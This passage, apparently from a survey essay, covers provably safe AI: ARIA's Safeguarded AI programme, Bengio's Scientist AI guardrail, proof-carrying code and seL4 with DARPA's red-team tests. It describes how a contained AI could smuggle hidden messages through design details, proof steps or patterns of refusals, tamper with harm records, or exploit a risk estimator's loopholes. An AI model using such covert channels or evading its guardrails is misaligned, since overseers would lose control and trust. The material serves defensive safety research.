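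He was largely right about proofs. AI models have since become much better at writing them, and an £18 million project would have had trouble keeping up with companies that spend billions. The argument is weaker for the second step of the workflow, which turns a large model into a controller that is easy to verify, because a more capable general model is no easier to verify. Dalrymple's answer is to leave the large model unverified and keep it in a container, where it writes ordinary software and small neural networks that each do one job. People take these out and use them only after checking the proofs.

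ARIA gave another reason for moving the applications work to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA said the pace of progress had proved that assumption false.

### The 2026 plan

Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools, now the first of two parts, and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. Her reasons are that AI has progressed faster than expected and that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

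The case for cybersecurity is that software is much easier to specify than a power grid. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to find an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers prove that no such input exists, the attack can't succeed. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. As a precedent, she cites verified military software that withstood expert attackers.

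Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power stations and water systems once communicated over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. A firewall that provably blocks unauthorised messages could protect old equipment that is too expensive to replace.

ARIA offered £20 million for this work in May 2026 and has since funded eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals sets out an eight-week cycle:

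1. For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets a specification.
2. For one week, an independent group of attackers, who have been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the team studies the results and chooses a new target, usually a more ambitious one.

A team that starts in September 2026 can complete about eight cycles before the programme ends. The attackers' week is a good test of the specification as well as the software. If the attackers break a component whose proof is correct, the specification left something out or an assumption about the hardware or the surroundings was false. Few other projects in this field test their specifications by having people try to get around them.

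Even complete success would not prevent most of the cost of cybercrime. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of that cost comes from attacks on software alone. The rest involves methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers, which a proof about a program doesn't prevent. ARIA values a robust solution to software-only attacks at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide, assuming that defenders everywhere adopt it.

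### The mathematical thesis and Kolm

The grid involves switches that are either open or closed, currents that vary continuously, random weather, and people whose behaviour has no known probabilities. Each is modelled with its own branch of mathematics. ARIA's theory teams are looking for a common language in which engineers can combine these models and prove properties of the combined model.

They were to present it in a single document of about 300 pages by September 2026. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog, Dalrymple first narrowed the effort and released all but a few teams from the main project. The remaining teams would focus on core software, some example applications, and a general theory of how to build systems from smaller ones. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the theory projects as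 closed and still described the document as the "intended output".

Capucci and Myers (2026) published some of the mathematics separately in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which studies how to combine proofs that the parts of a system are stable. A *Lyapunov function* assigns each state a number that falls as the system settles, much like the certificate for the fault counter.

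A power grid can be unstable even if each of its regions is stable in isolation. Suppose each of two neighbouring regions halves its own disturbance every minute, but also picks up 30% of its neighbour's. If both start with a disturbance of 1, each has 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 after a minute, and the disturbances die out. If each picks up 60% instead, each has 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 after a minute, and the disturbances grow. So a proof that the whole grid is stable also has to show that the regions pass little enough disturbance to each other.

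In a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple also described a new proof database, Kolm. He expects large numbers of AI agents to work together on one very large proof, whereas existing proof software is designed for people, who usually work on one file at a time. Kolm checks each piece of the proof as the agents add it. It should eventually accept results that Lean has already checked, and Lean users should be able to use Kolm. At the time of the interview, the code was public but at a very early stage.

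In her thesis, Ammann hopes this kind of infrastructure will do for uncertain knowledge what the relational model of 1970 did for business records. That model led to the databases most organisations use today. This is a lot to expect from a programme with about a year left, and she lists maintaining the tools after 2027 as an open question.

### Answers with only one solution

A specification usually allows many outputs, which lets an untrusted AI choose among them for its own purposes. For example, it could hide a message to another AI in the engravings on a part it has designed. To prevent this, Dalrymple proposes asking only questions with a single correct answer, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse.

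His example is a protective mask. The specification would set the cost, weight and filtering efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers in order of priority. One might be the smoothness of the surface and the next the uniformity of its curvature. The AI would have to prove that exactly one design ranks first.

A water tank is simple enough to test the idea by hand. Suppose the tank must be a rectangular box that holds 12 cubic metres, with sides in whole metres. There are 18 possible designs, if swapping the length, width or height counts as a different design.

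| Rule added | Designs left |
|---|---|
| Holds 12 m³, with sides in whole metres | 18 |
| Uses the least material | 3 |
| Is as low as possible | 2 |
| Has its longer side running north–south | 1 |

The second rule leaves only boxes with sides of 2, 2 and 3 metres, which have a surface area of 32 m². The last two rules fix the orientation. With all four rules, the AI has to return a tank 3 metres long, 2 metres wide and 2 metres high.

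It's easy to get a unique answer if it doesn't have to be a good one. An engineer could replace the last three rules with one that picks the design that comes first in numerical order. The answer would be a tower 1 metre long, 1 metre wide and 12 metres high, which would probably fall over. This is why the order of the criteria matters so much.

The uniqueness also has to cover every detail of the output. Suppose the engineer allows sides of any length, with a tolerance of 1 millimetre, and the AI gives each length to a thousandth of a millimetre. It can choose among about 1,000 values for each side, or about a billion combinations for the three, each of which could encode a different message. The specification would have to fix the rounding, the file format and even the file's name.

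The proof is a harder case because the same result usually has many proofs, and an AI could hide a message in its choice of steps. Only the proof checker should therefore receive the proof, and the operator should delete it afterwards. An AI can also send a 100-bit message by choosing which of 100 questions to refuse, so operators would need a rule such as ending the session after the first refusal.

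None of this makes the answer safe, because the tank with the least material may have walls too weak to hold the water if nobody wrote a rule about strength. Dalrymple accepts this limit, since he would use the method only where people can reliably audit the specification. Ranked tiebreakers also bring back some of the pressure to keep raising a score, which a reachable threshold would remove. A sensible engineer would make strength a requirement with a generous margin and apply the tiebreakers only to designs that meet it. The AI also shouldn't choose the tiebreakers, because whoever chooses them can determine which design wins.

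Proving that an answer is the best can be much harder than finding a good one. A person can compare 18 tanks in a few minutes. But 100 generators that can each be on or off in every hour of a day have 2²⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules, and the AI would have to prove that none of them is better than the one it chose. Mathematicians have good methods for some problems of this kind, but not for all.

Dalrymple estimates that tasks that can be specified this way generate 5–12% of GDP, which is a lot of money but much less than unrestricted AI could produce. Designing a mask is one such task, but teaching a class or negotiating a contract almost certainly isn't.

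He considers the container the easier part, and thinks it could hold a superintelligent AI for at least another 20 or 30 years. He expects AI companies to reach the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND within a few years, because they fear spies. But RAND's levels concern outsiders stealing a model, and containing a superintelligent AI may require different precautions.

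### The agreement behind the plan

A gatekeeper does not protect against an AI that someone else runs without one. Dalrymple therefore assumed from 2022 to 2025 that every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use his method or an equivalent one. He used a simple game in the 2024 thesis to show when such an agreement could work.

Two developers can either race ahead with unrestricted AI or use only verified AI until the world is safe enough to lift the restriction. Verified AI earns less in the meantime, and the model discounts later gains by 5.33% a year. If the wait lasts T years and verified AI earns a share s of what unrestricted AI would, the agreement keeps this fraction of the total value:

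s(1 − dᵀ) + dᵀ, where d = 1/1.0533.

| Situation | Wait | Share earned meanwhile | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| What they might believe after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| What might then be true | 10 years | 17% | 66% |

The length of the wait matters more than the income during it. With a ten-year wait, increasing the share from 5% to 12% raises the value kept only from 62% to 64%.

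Suppose that two developers can race to build unrestricted AI, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race, each can expect 25. If only one races, that developer can expect about 50. An agreement worth 23 to each is therefore worse than racing. An agreement worth 40 would be better for both, but each would gain by breaking it. An agreement worth 54 or 66 is stable once both have joined, although neither would want to join alone. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would move the world from the first case, where an agreement is worse than racing, to the last, where it is stable.

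He now believes this chance has gone. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported on China's effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Dalrymple argues that the effort has ruined the prospects for a slowdown whether or not it succeeds, because Chinese leaders have enough reason to think it will. He adds that people have become less worried about a disaster since about 2024, and that some governments and companies would now rather race than have everyone slow down.

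This change in beliefs can alter the developers' choice in the game. If they put the chance of disaster at 10% and expect the loser to keep half as much as the winner, each can expect 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 from a race, which is more than the agreement offers even with a ten-year wait. The race looks better only because the developers are more optimistic about doing without the verification technology, which is no worse than before.

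### What the tools are for now

Dalrymple now expects both rogue AI systems and many well-behaved ones. He wants the well-behaved ones to form a coalition against the rogue ones, and thinks they could cooperate much better if they could prove things to one another. One AI might prove, for example, that the software it offers another has no hidden functions. They could also build defences with narrow guarantees. He imagines an automated factory that builds other factories for protective masks, with a proof that those factories can make nothing else. This defence would not require anyone to predict what a new virus does.

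In this plan, the coalition needs many AIs that are already trustworthy, whereas the 2024 workflow was meant to let people use an AI without knowing whether it was trustworthy. Dalrymple thinks recent models justify optimism about this, partly because of long philosophical conversations he has had with them, but he admits that he can't pass this evidence on to others. Ammann is more cautious. Her thesis leaves open whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

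ARIA's aim is more modest than the agreement or the coalition. It wants formal verification to become cheap enough that companies use it for important software, and it hopes to change what engineers and regulators believe is possible. This aim could succeed without a treaty, because a utility that installs a verified firewall is better protected even if no other utility does the same.

### The case for mandatory verification

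People who still want to require verification by law or treaty object that voluntary use leaves out the developers who matter most. A company that is careless about risk has little reason to accept a slower and less profitable method. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable general AI, which also implies that leaving it optional is dangerous.

Certificates could make such a rule easier to enforce, because rivals wouldn't have to trust one another. An inspector from one country could run a proof checker on a certificate from another, as Dalrymple intended when he made the tools open source. But a certificate covers only the system it describes, so it can't show that a country has no second, uncertified system in a hidden data centre. A treaty would also need inspections or chip controls, and those controls would be harder to apply if China's chip industry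 no longer needed ASML.

Supporters can reply that political feasibility changes. Dalrymple still thinks the method is technically feasible, and says countries would coordinate easily if they all believed the risk of catastrophe was at least 50%. He considers a warning serious enough to change their minds conceivable but unlikely. If one came, governments could require verification only if usable tools already existed, which is a good reason to build them before there is an agreement. It is much less clear that the tools would be ready for the general-purpose systems such a law would most need to cover, since ARIA is starting with firewalls and other software whose behaviour engineers can specify.

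Dalrymple sees more hope for a narrower agreement between the United States and China to offer the most capable models only to approved organisations. Both countries would give up less because they could go on competing. Such an agreement would reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists, but it wouldn't require anyone to prove that the models are safe.

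## Estimating the probability of harm: Bengio's Scientist AI

A gatekeeper that accepts only proofs can't approve any action until people have a world model they trust. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, wants an AI to learn the model from data instead. It would infer which theories explain the data, estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance exceeds a limit. He calls the system Scientist AI because it is meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own.

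### Averaging over theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the other estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it adopts the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the risk, but one member with a far-fetched theory can block any action. The committee therefore has to consider how plausible each theory is.

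Bayes' rule gives each theory τ a weight. The *prior* P(τ) is its weight before any data, and the *posterior* P(τ | D) is its weight after the data D:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′).

P(D | τ) is the probability of seeing the data if τ is true, and the sum covers every theory τ′. Let x be a proposed action and its circumstances, and let H = 1 mean that harm occurs. The averaged probability of harm is

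P(H = 1 | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) P(H = 1 | x, τ, D).

Suppose a grid controller proposes to run a power line above its usual load, and three theories about the line remain.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of a blackout | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is sound | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Its joints have aged | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Its breaker is faulty | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

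The average is about 0.6%, and most of it comes from the least plausible theory. With a limit of 2%, the action goes ahead.

A more cautious operator could use the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. If a theory needs a weight of at least 5% to count as plausible, the estimate is 1% and the guardrail allows the action. Lowering that cut-off to 1% raises the estimate to 50% on the same evidence, and the guardrail blocks the action.

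More evidence can settle whether to block the action. If a new sensor reading is 20 times as likely with a faulty breaker as under either of the other theories, the weight of the faulty-breaker theory rises to 17% and the average to 8.5%. The operator would then block the action under any of these rules.

### Bounds for independent and dependent data

The 2024 paper proves two main results about such cautious estimates. The first is that the weight of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate. This result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the theories can be numbered in a list, that no two make identical predictions, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero.

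For this case, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. After enough data, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's, because the true theory then has the largest weight and another theory can have a larger product only if its harm probability is higher. In the table, the faulty-breaker theory has the largest product, so this rule gives 50% and blocks the action. However, the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so an operator can't tell when the bound starts to hold.

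An AI's observations usually aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The weight of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far. The reciprocal of this weight is a supermartingale, like the certificate for the fault counter, so by Ville's inequality, the weight never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This gives a rule for choosing the cut-off:

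1. Rank the theories by weight.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest harm probability among the theories that remain.

If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. For the power line, an α of 5% or 1% keeps the same theories as the simpler cut-offs. If the three theories began with equal priors, an α of 5% gives about 85% confidence that the estimate is never too low, and an α of 1% gives about 97%.

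The required cut-off shrinks quickly as the list of theories grows. With a million equally likely theories, α must be below one in 20 million to give 95% confidence that the bound holds, and below one in a trillion to keep the probability that it fails to at most one in a million. Very implausible theories could then block an action, and the AI might be allowed to do almost nothing.

### The exploding bandit experiment

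Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a *bandit*, a simulated slot machine with several arms whose average rewards the player has to learn. Theirs had ten arms, each with some of ten possible features. The AI could see each arm's features, but not the list of features that counted towards the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features on that list, and each pull added random noise. There were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the AI began by treating them as equally likely.

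The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous. An episode lasted up to 25 pulls and ended early if the machine exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Harm estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
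| True probability, which a real guardrail couldn't know | Almost no explosions with a strict enough limit, but many with a limit of 10% |
| Average over theories | No explosions with strict limits, but frequent ones with looser limits |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost everything |
| Worst plausible theory, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejected anything |
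| Worst plausible theory, α in between | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as with α near 0 |

Even a guardrail that uses the true probabilities is unsafe if its limit is too loose. If an AI takes a 10% risk of an explosion on each of 25 pulls, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The average did well partly because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the AI used as its prior, which made the prior exactly right. Nobody can count on having an exactly right prior for a power grid. The cautious rule needs only a known lower bound on the true theory's prior probability to choose α.

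The researchers also checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Since each list had a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. For larger values, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an arm had a true explosion risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The estimate did well overall because of the safer arms, where underestimating the risk would have mattered less. Anyone testing such a guardrail should therefore report its errors on dangerous actions separately.

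### The fuller design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve co-authors, proposes a complete system built around this idea. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. The system is meant to help scientists, support safer AI research, and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Its training objective would be independent of its interactions with the world, to keep it from acquiring goals.

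Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail:

1. Software labels the training data to separate facts from claims. A measurement or a proved theorem counts as a fact. A sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website becomes a record that the society made this claim in 2025.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements.
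3. A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might explain the evidence. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them. When someone has made a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true.
4. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm with and without the release. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would add too much risk.
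5. Ordinary code that people can audit decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

The first and third steps should stop the Predictor from imitating people. A standard language model learns to continue a salesman's pitch as the salesman would. The Predictor should instead learn why he made the pitch, perhaps because the product works or because he is paid on commission.

The guardrail in the fourth step measures added risk in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to two in a million is the same size as a rise from 50% to 67%. People who have agreed on a risk limit for blackouts would therefore need to add an absolute limit on p.

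The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. When it isn't, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action. They add that many answers that are each acceptable could together cause serious harm, so engineers would have to check the total risk separately.

### Whether the Predictor stays free of goals

A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make the world easier to forecast. For example, an AI that predicts electricity demand could persuade customers to follow a fixed routine. The 2026 design tries to prevent this with *consequence invariance*, meaning training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers must not choose between versions based on what happened after release. But they can add later observations to the data for a new training run.

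Publishing a prediction can also make it true. A blackout warning could cause the blackout by making everyone charge their batteries at once, while a reassuring forecast would also have proved accurate. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor to treat its published answer as an outside intervention and estimate the effects. Audited code would then choose between the answers that would prove accurate if published, for instance by taking the safer one.

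They illustrate the invariance with a number that moves up or down partly according to the Predictor's own forecasts. A fully invariant Predictor can't steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it has to treat up and down symmetrically. It could still steer the number to zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has.

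A Predictor could also acquire a hidden goal by accident. To limit this risk, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the exact posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase the share in a group. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

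If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The bound is easy to calculate from C and R, but nobody can compute either directly. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. To allow this, its guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 messages for each user. If one Predictor in 100 makes each mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 mistakes is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

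The example makes the danger look much smaller than it may be, although Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned that flattery never harms anyone. That single misconception could cause all 10,000 mistakes, so R would be at least one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a misconception would tend to conflict with other statements in the data, and training would penalise the conflict. This is plausible for flattery, which people have written about a lot, but less so for a harm with little or no record.

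### Whether the true theory is on the list

Both bounds from 2024 require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. An appendix shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but the AI considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Ten more heads than tails makes the first theory almost 5,000 times as plausible as the second. After 1,000 tosses, a gap of ten or more in either direction is normal. The AI will keep switching between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other, however long it watches.

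The 2026 paper addresses this by allowing any theory that people can express in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. This should cover every known scientific model, but including more theories leaves less prior weight for each one. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that strongly favours short descriptions. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down might then have a prior of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. The cautious rule from 2024 would need an even smaller α, and the guardrail would have to consider extremely implausible theories.

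Bengio and colleagues had already proposed addressing this in 2024 by finding bounds that need only partial explanations. People often make careful decisions by imagining what could go wrong, without a theory that explains everything. Bengio and colleagues list finding such bounds as an open problem, along with limiting excessive caution, for which they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

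### Whether people could read the theories

An engineer can audit a hand-written grid model line by line, but most of what the Predictor learns would be in a neural network's parameters. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that a full theory will generally be too large to calculate with. People could read the Explainer's statements instead of the parameters. For the power line, these might include "the joints were last replaced in 1998" and "the breaker failed its last test", each with a probability.

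This would be more useful than a risk estimate alone, because an engineer who knows the breaker passed its test could object. But a readable explanation may not be the real reason for an answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor calculates its answer from the probabilities of these statements, so an explanation that doesn't support the answer would create an inconsistency that training penalises. But the Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. They concede that it could hold beliefs that no sentence expresses, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

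The words could also change their meaning. If the Predictor has learned a slightly wrong concept of "failed", the explanation will look normal to the engineer. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations and contradictions in the data to keep the meanings stable, and suggest testing whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to differently worded questions. Such tests would take few resources and be a good place to start.

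### How the estimate differs from a proof

The harm bounds are theorems, but a particular risk estimate depends on inputs that a proof checker can't verify, such as the prior. Two engineers with the same data and different priors can calculate different risks without either making a mistake.

Approximation error is another problem. The researchers could calculate the posterior exactly for 1,024 theories, but a realistic system would have to approximate it with a neural network. If the network is accurate to within half a percentage point, an operator with a 2% limit can allow for the error by blocking everything above 1.5%. For the same method to work with a limit of one in a million, the error would have to be smaller than one in a million. The 2026 paper argues that confident mistakes become rare as training continues, but doesn't rule them out in any particular case.

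The estimate also depends on what counts as harm. Scientist AI would let people describe harm in ordinary language, and it should give weight to every plausible interpretation. Such a description is easier to read than a formula, but a learned system has to interpret it.

Data can't always show which interpretation is right. The 2024 paper compares the theory that H means "harm has occurred" with the theory that H means "someone has recorded harm". Both make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data can't favour the first. An AI could then keep blackouts from being recorded by disabling the meters. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and uses the one that predicts more harm. This could stop the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counts tampering itself as harm.

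Despite these weaknesses, an estimate may be the best option where nobody can write a world model, and the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI is loose enough to include it. However, the safety guarantee in the 2026 paper holds only relative to the posterior, so an honest Predictor can approve a disastrous action if the data contain no sign of the hazard.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hadn't decided what its final product would be. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI.

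The main published result so far is the theory. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements, but no finished method, for the software that separates facts from claims. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no measurements from a working Scientist AI.

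The page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence, researchers masked some of its internal activations or added noise to them. The models easily identified the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use such masking during training, so LawZero raises the possibility that a model could detect that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to whether tests can be trusted, but it doesn't show how well Scientist AI would predict harm.

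LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. The safety theorem offers limited support for this use, because it concerns hidden goals in the Predictor and doesn't cover inputs designed to fool the Predictor. An untrustworthy agent under the guardrail would have a reason to produce such inputs. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator, and the 2026 paper leaves most of that problem to future work. The theorem is also designed around a Predictor trained from scratch, so a guardrail made by adapting an existing language model would need separate evidence that it is safe.

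## Building from verified components, and showing the proof to others

Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each action. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro instead propose surrounding AI with hardware and software that cannot break certain simple rules, however capable the AI is. They would prove that each small part follows its rule, then build larger systems from those parts.

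### Programs that carry proofs

The central idea is *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In Tegmark and Omohundro's version, it would work like this:

1. People write a specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. The operating system checks the proof and refuses to run the program if the check fails. It can remember which programs have passed, so it checks each one only once.
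4. The chip refuses to run any software that lacks such a proof.

*Provably compliant hardware* is a device that can be proved to follow its rule. A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks that a rule is met before it allows a physical action, such as launching a drone. A *meta-contract* controls how people may change the rule, for example by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks. They think networks are valuable because they learn so well, but ordinary code could do the same job once the learning is over. An AI would therefore translate what a network has learned into code that a prover can handle. This is the weakest step in the plan, because the paper gives no example of anyone doing it for a network with the abilities of a language model, and the resulting program would still need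 a specification.

The plan is more realistic for ordinary software, where AI already writes many of the proofs. In a 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said his team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

### What a device can prove

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. In their plan, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, so the group would have to bypass all four checks. They also suggest several ways to limit where, when and for how long an AI can run. Each device's proof would rely on assumptions that it can't itself establish.

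| Device | What engineers could prove | What they would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesiser | It accepts no order for a sequence on a list of pathogens | The list is complete, and the chemistry produces what the software ordered |
| Chip limited by place | It stops when its location module reports a position outside the permitted area | The satellite signals are genuine, and nobody has altered the module |
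| AI with an expiry date | It doesn't start after that date | Nobody can set back the clock |
| Chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens | It stops when it has no valid token | Only the regulator can issue tokens, and nobody can bypass the check |

The tokens could also serve as an off switch. If each token lasts an hour, a regulator that stops issuing them shuts down every chip within an hour. But a thief with the regulator's secret key could keep the chips running, and an attacker who blocks the tokens could shut down a hospital's computers.

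A guarantee for each part can fail to protect the whole, as the synthesiser example shows. Two machines might each be guaranteed not to make a listed virus, but a customer could order half the sequence from each and join the halves without either machine breaking its rule. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover fragments, or the machines would have to share records of their orders.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate the property, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct for a formal model of a computer, because if no possible run violated the property, a list of every run would be a proof. However, the proof might be too long for anyone to find, and a violation might be too hard for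 any AI to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs against a capable attacker, but it doesn't rule out other ways of controlling AI.

### The seL4 microkernel

A *microkernel* is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory and which may exchange messages. The best-known verified one is seL4. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts it at about 10,000 lines of C code, with a proof of about 480,000 lines. seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving their tools. The kernel is still fast, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message, compared with 206 for an unverified microkernel.

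The main proof shows that the C code does only what a formal specification allows. This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Further proofs show that, without permission, a program can't change another program's data (integrity) or learn about it (confidentiality). The seL4 Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, announced in 2026 that the confidentiality proof was complete for 64-bit Arm processors. A separate tool proves that the compiled program has the same meaning as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler (Heiser 2026).

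But a microkernel does much less than a whole operating system. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that complex parts such as memory management run outside seL4, where the proof doesn't cover them. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other gaps:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct.
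- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.

Engineers can concentrate on this list instead of reviewing the whole kernel, and the developers have checked the unverified code by hand.

Experience with CompCert, a verified compiler, suggests looking for faults outside the verified parts of a system. In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported that his team had found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the team had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

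A verified program may still fail on a verified kernel, because the program's proof has to assume something about how the kernel responds to requests. Developers would normally take this assumption from the kernel's manual. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that nobody has fully proved that seL4's formal specification matches its manual. One difficult case is a request to wait for a signal from another program, because the kernel may handle any number of unrelated events before the signal arrives. Sison's group at UNSW Sydney has almost finished the proofs for some of these requests.

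### Red-team attacks on a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether verified parts could protect a whole vehicle. At the start of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), professional hackers spent six weeks attacking several vehicles, with full access to the source code. They took control of a small drone in flight. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they also gained enough access to crash Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

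Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the drone's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved, among other things, that the drone ignores any message without the right credentials or format. The hackers got another six weeks but failed to break in.

For a harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the drone's mission computer into two compartments and put unverified camera software in one of them. The hackers started with full control of that compartment. They destroyed the camera software but couldn't affect the flight. DARPA later repeated the attack on the helicopter while it was flying with two test pilots on board, and the hackers failed again.

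The argument for the drone's safety has three steps:

1. seL4 keeps the components apart, except for the channels that the designers allow.
2. Only one small component has a channel to the computer that flies the drone.
3. That component forwards a command only if the command has valid credentials.

No unauthorised command can reach the flight computer, whatever the camera software does. Engineers need to get the kernel, its configuration and one small component right, but they can leave the camera software as it is. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work on the helicopter.

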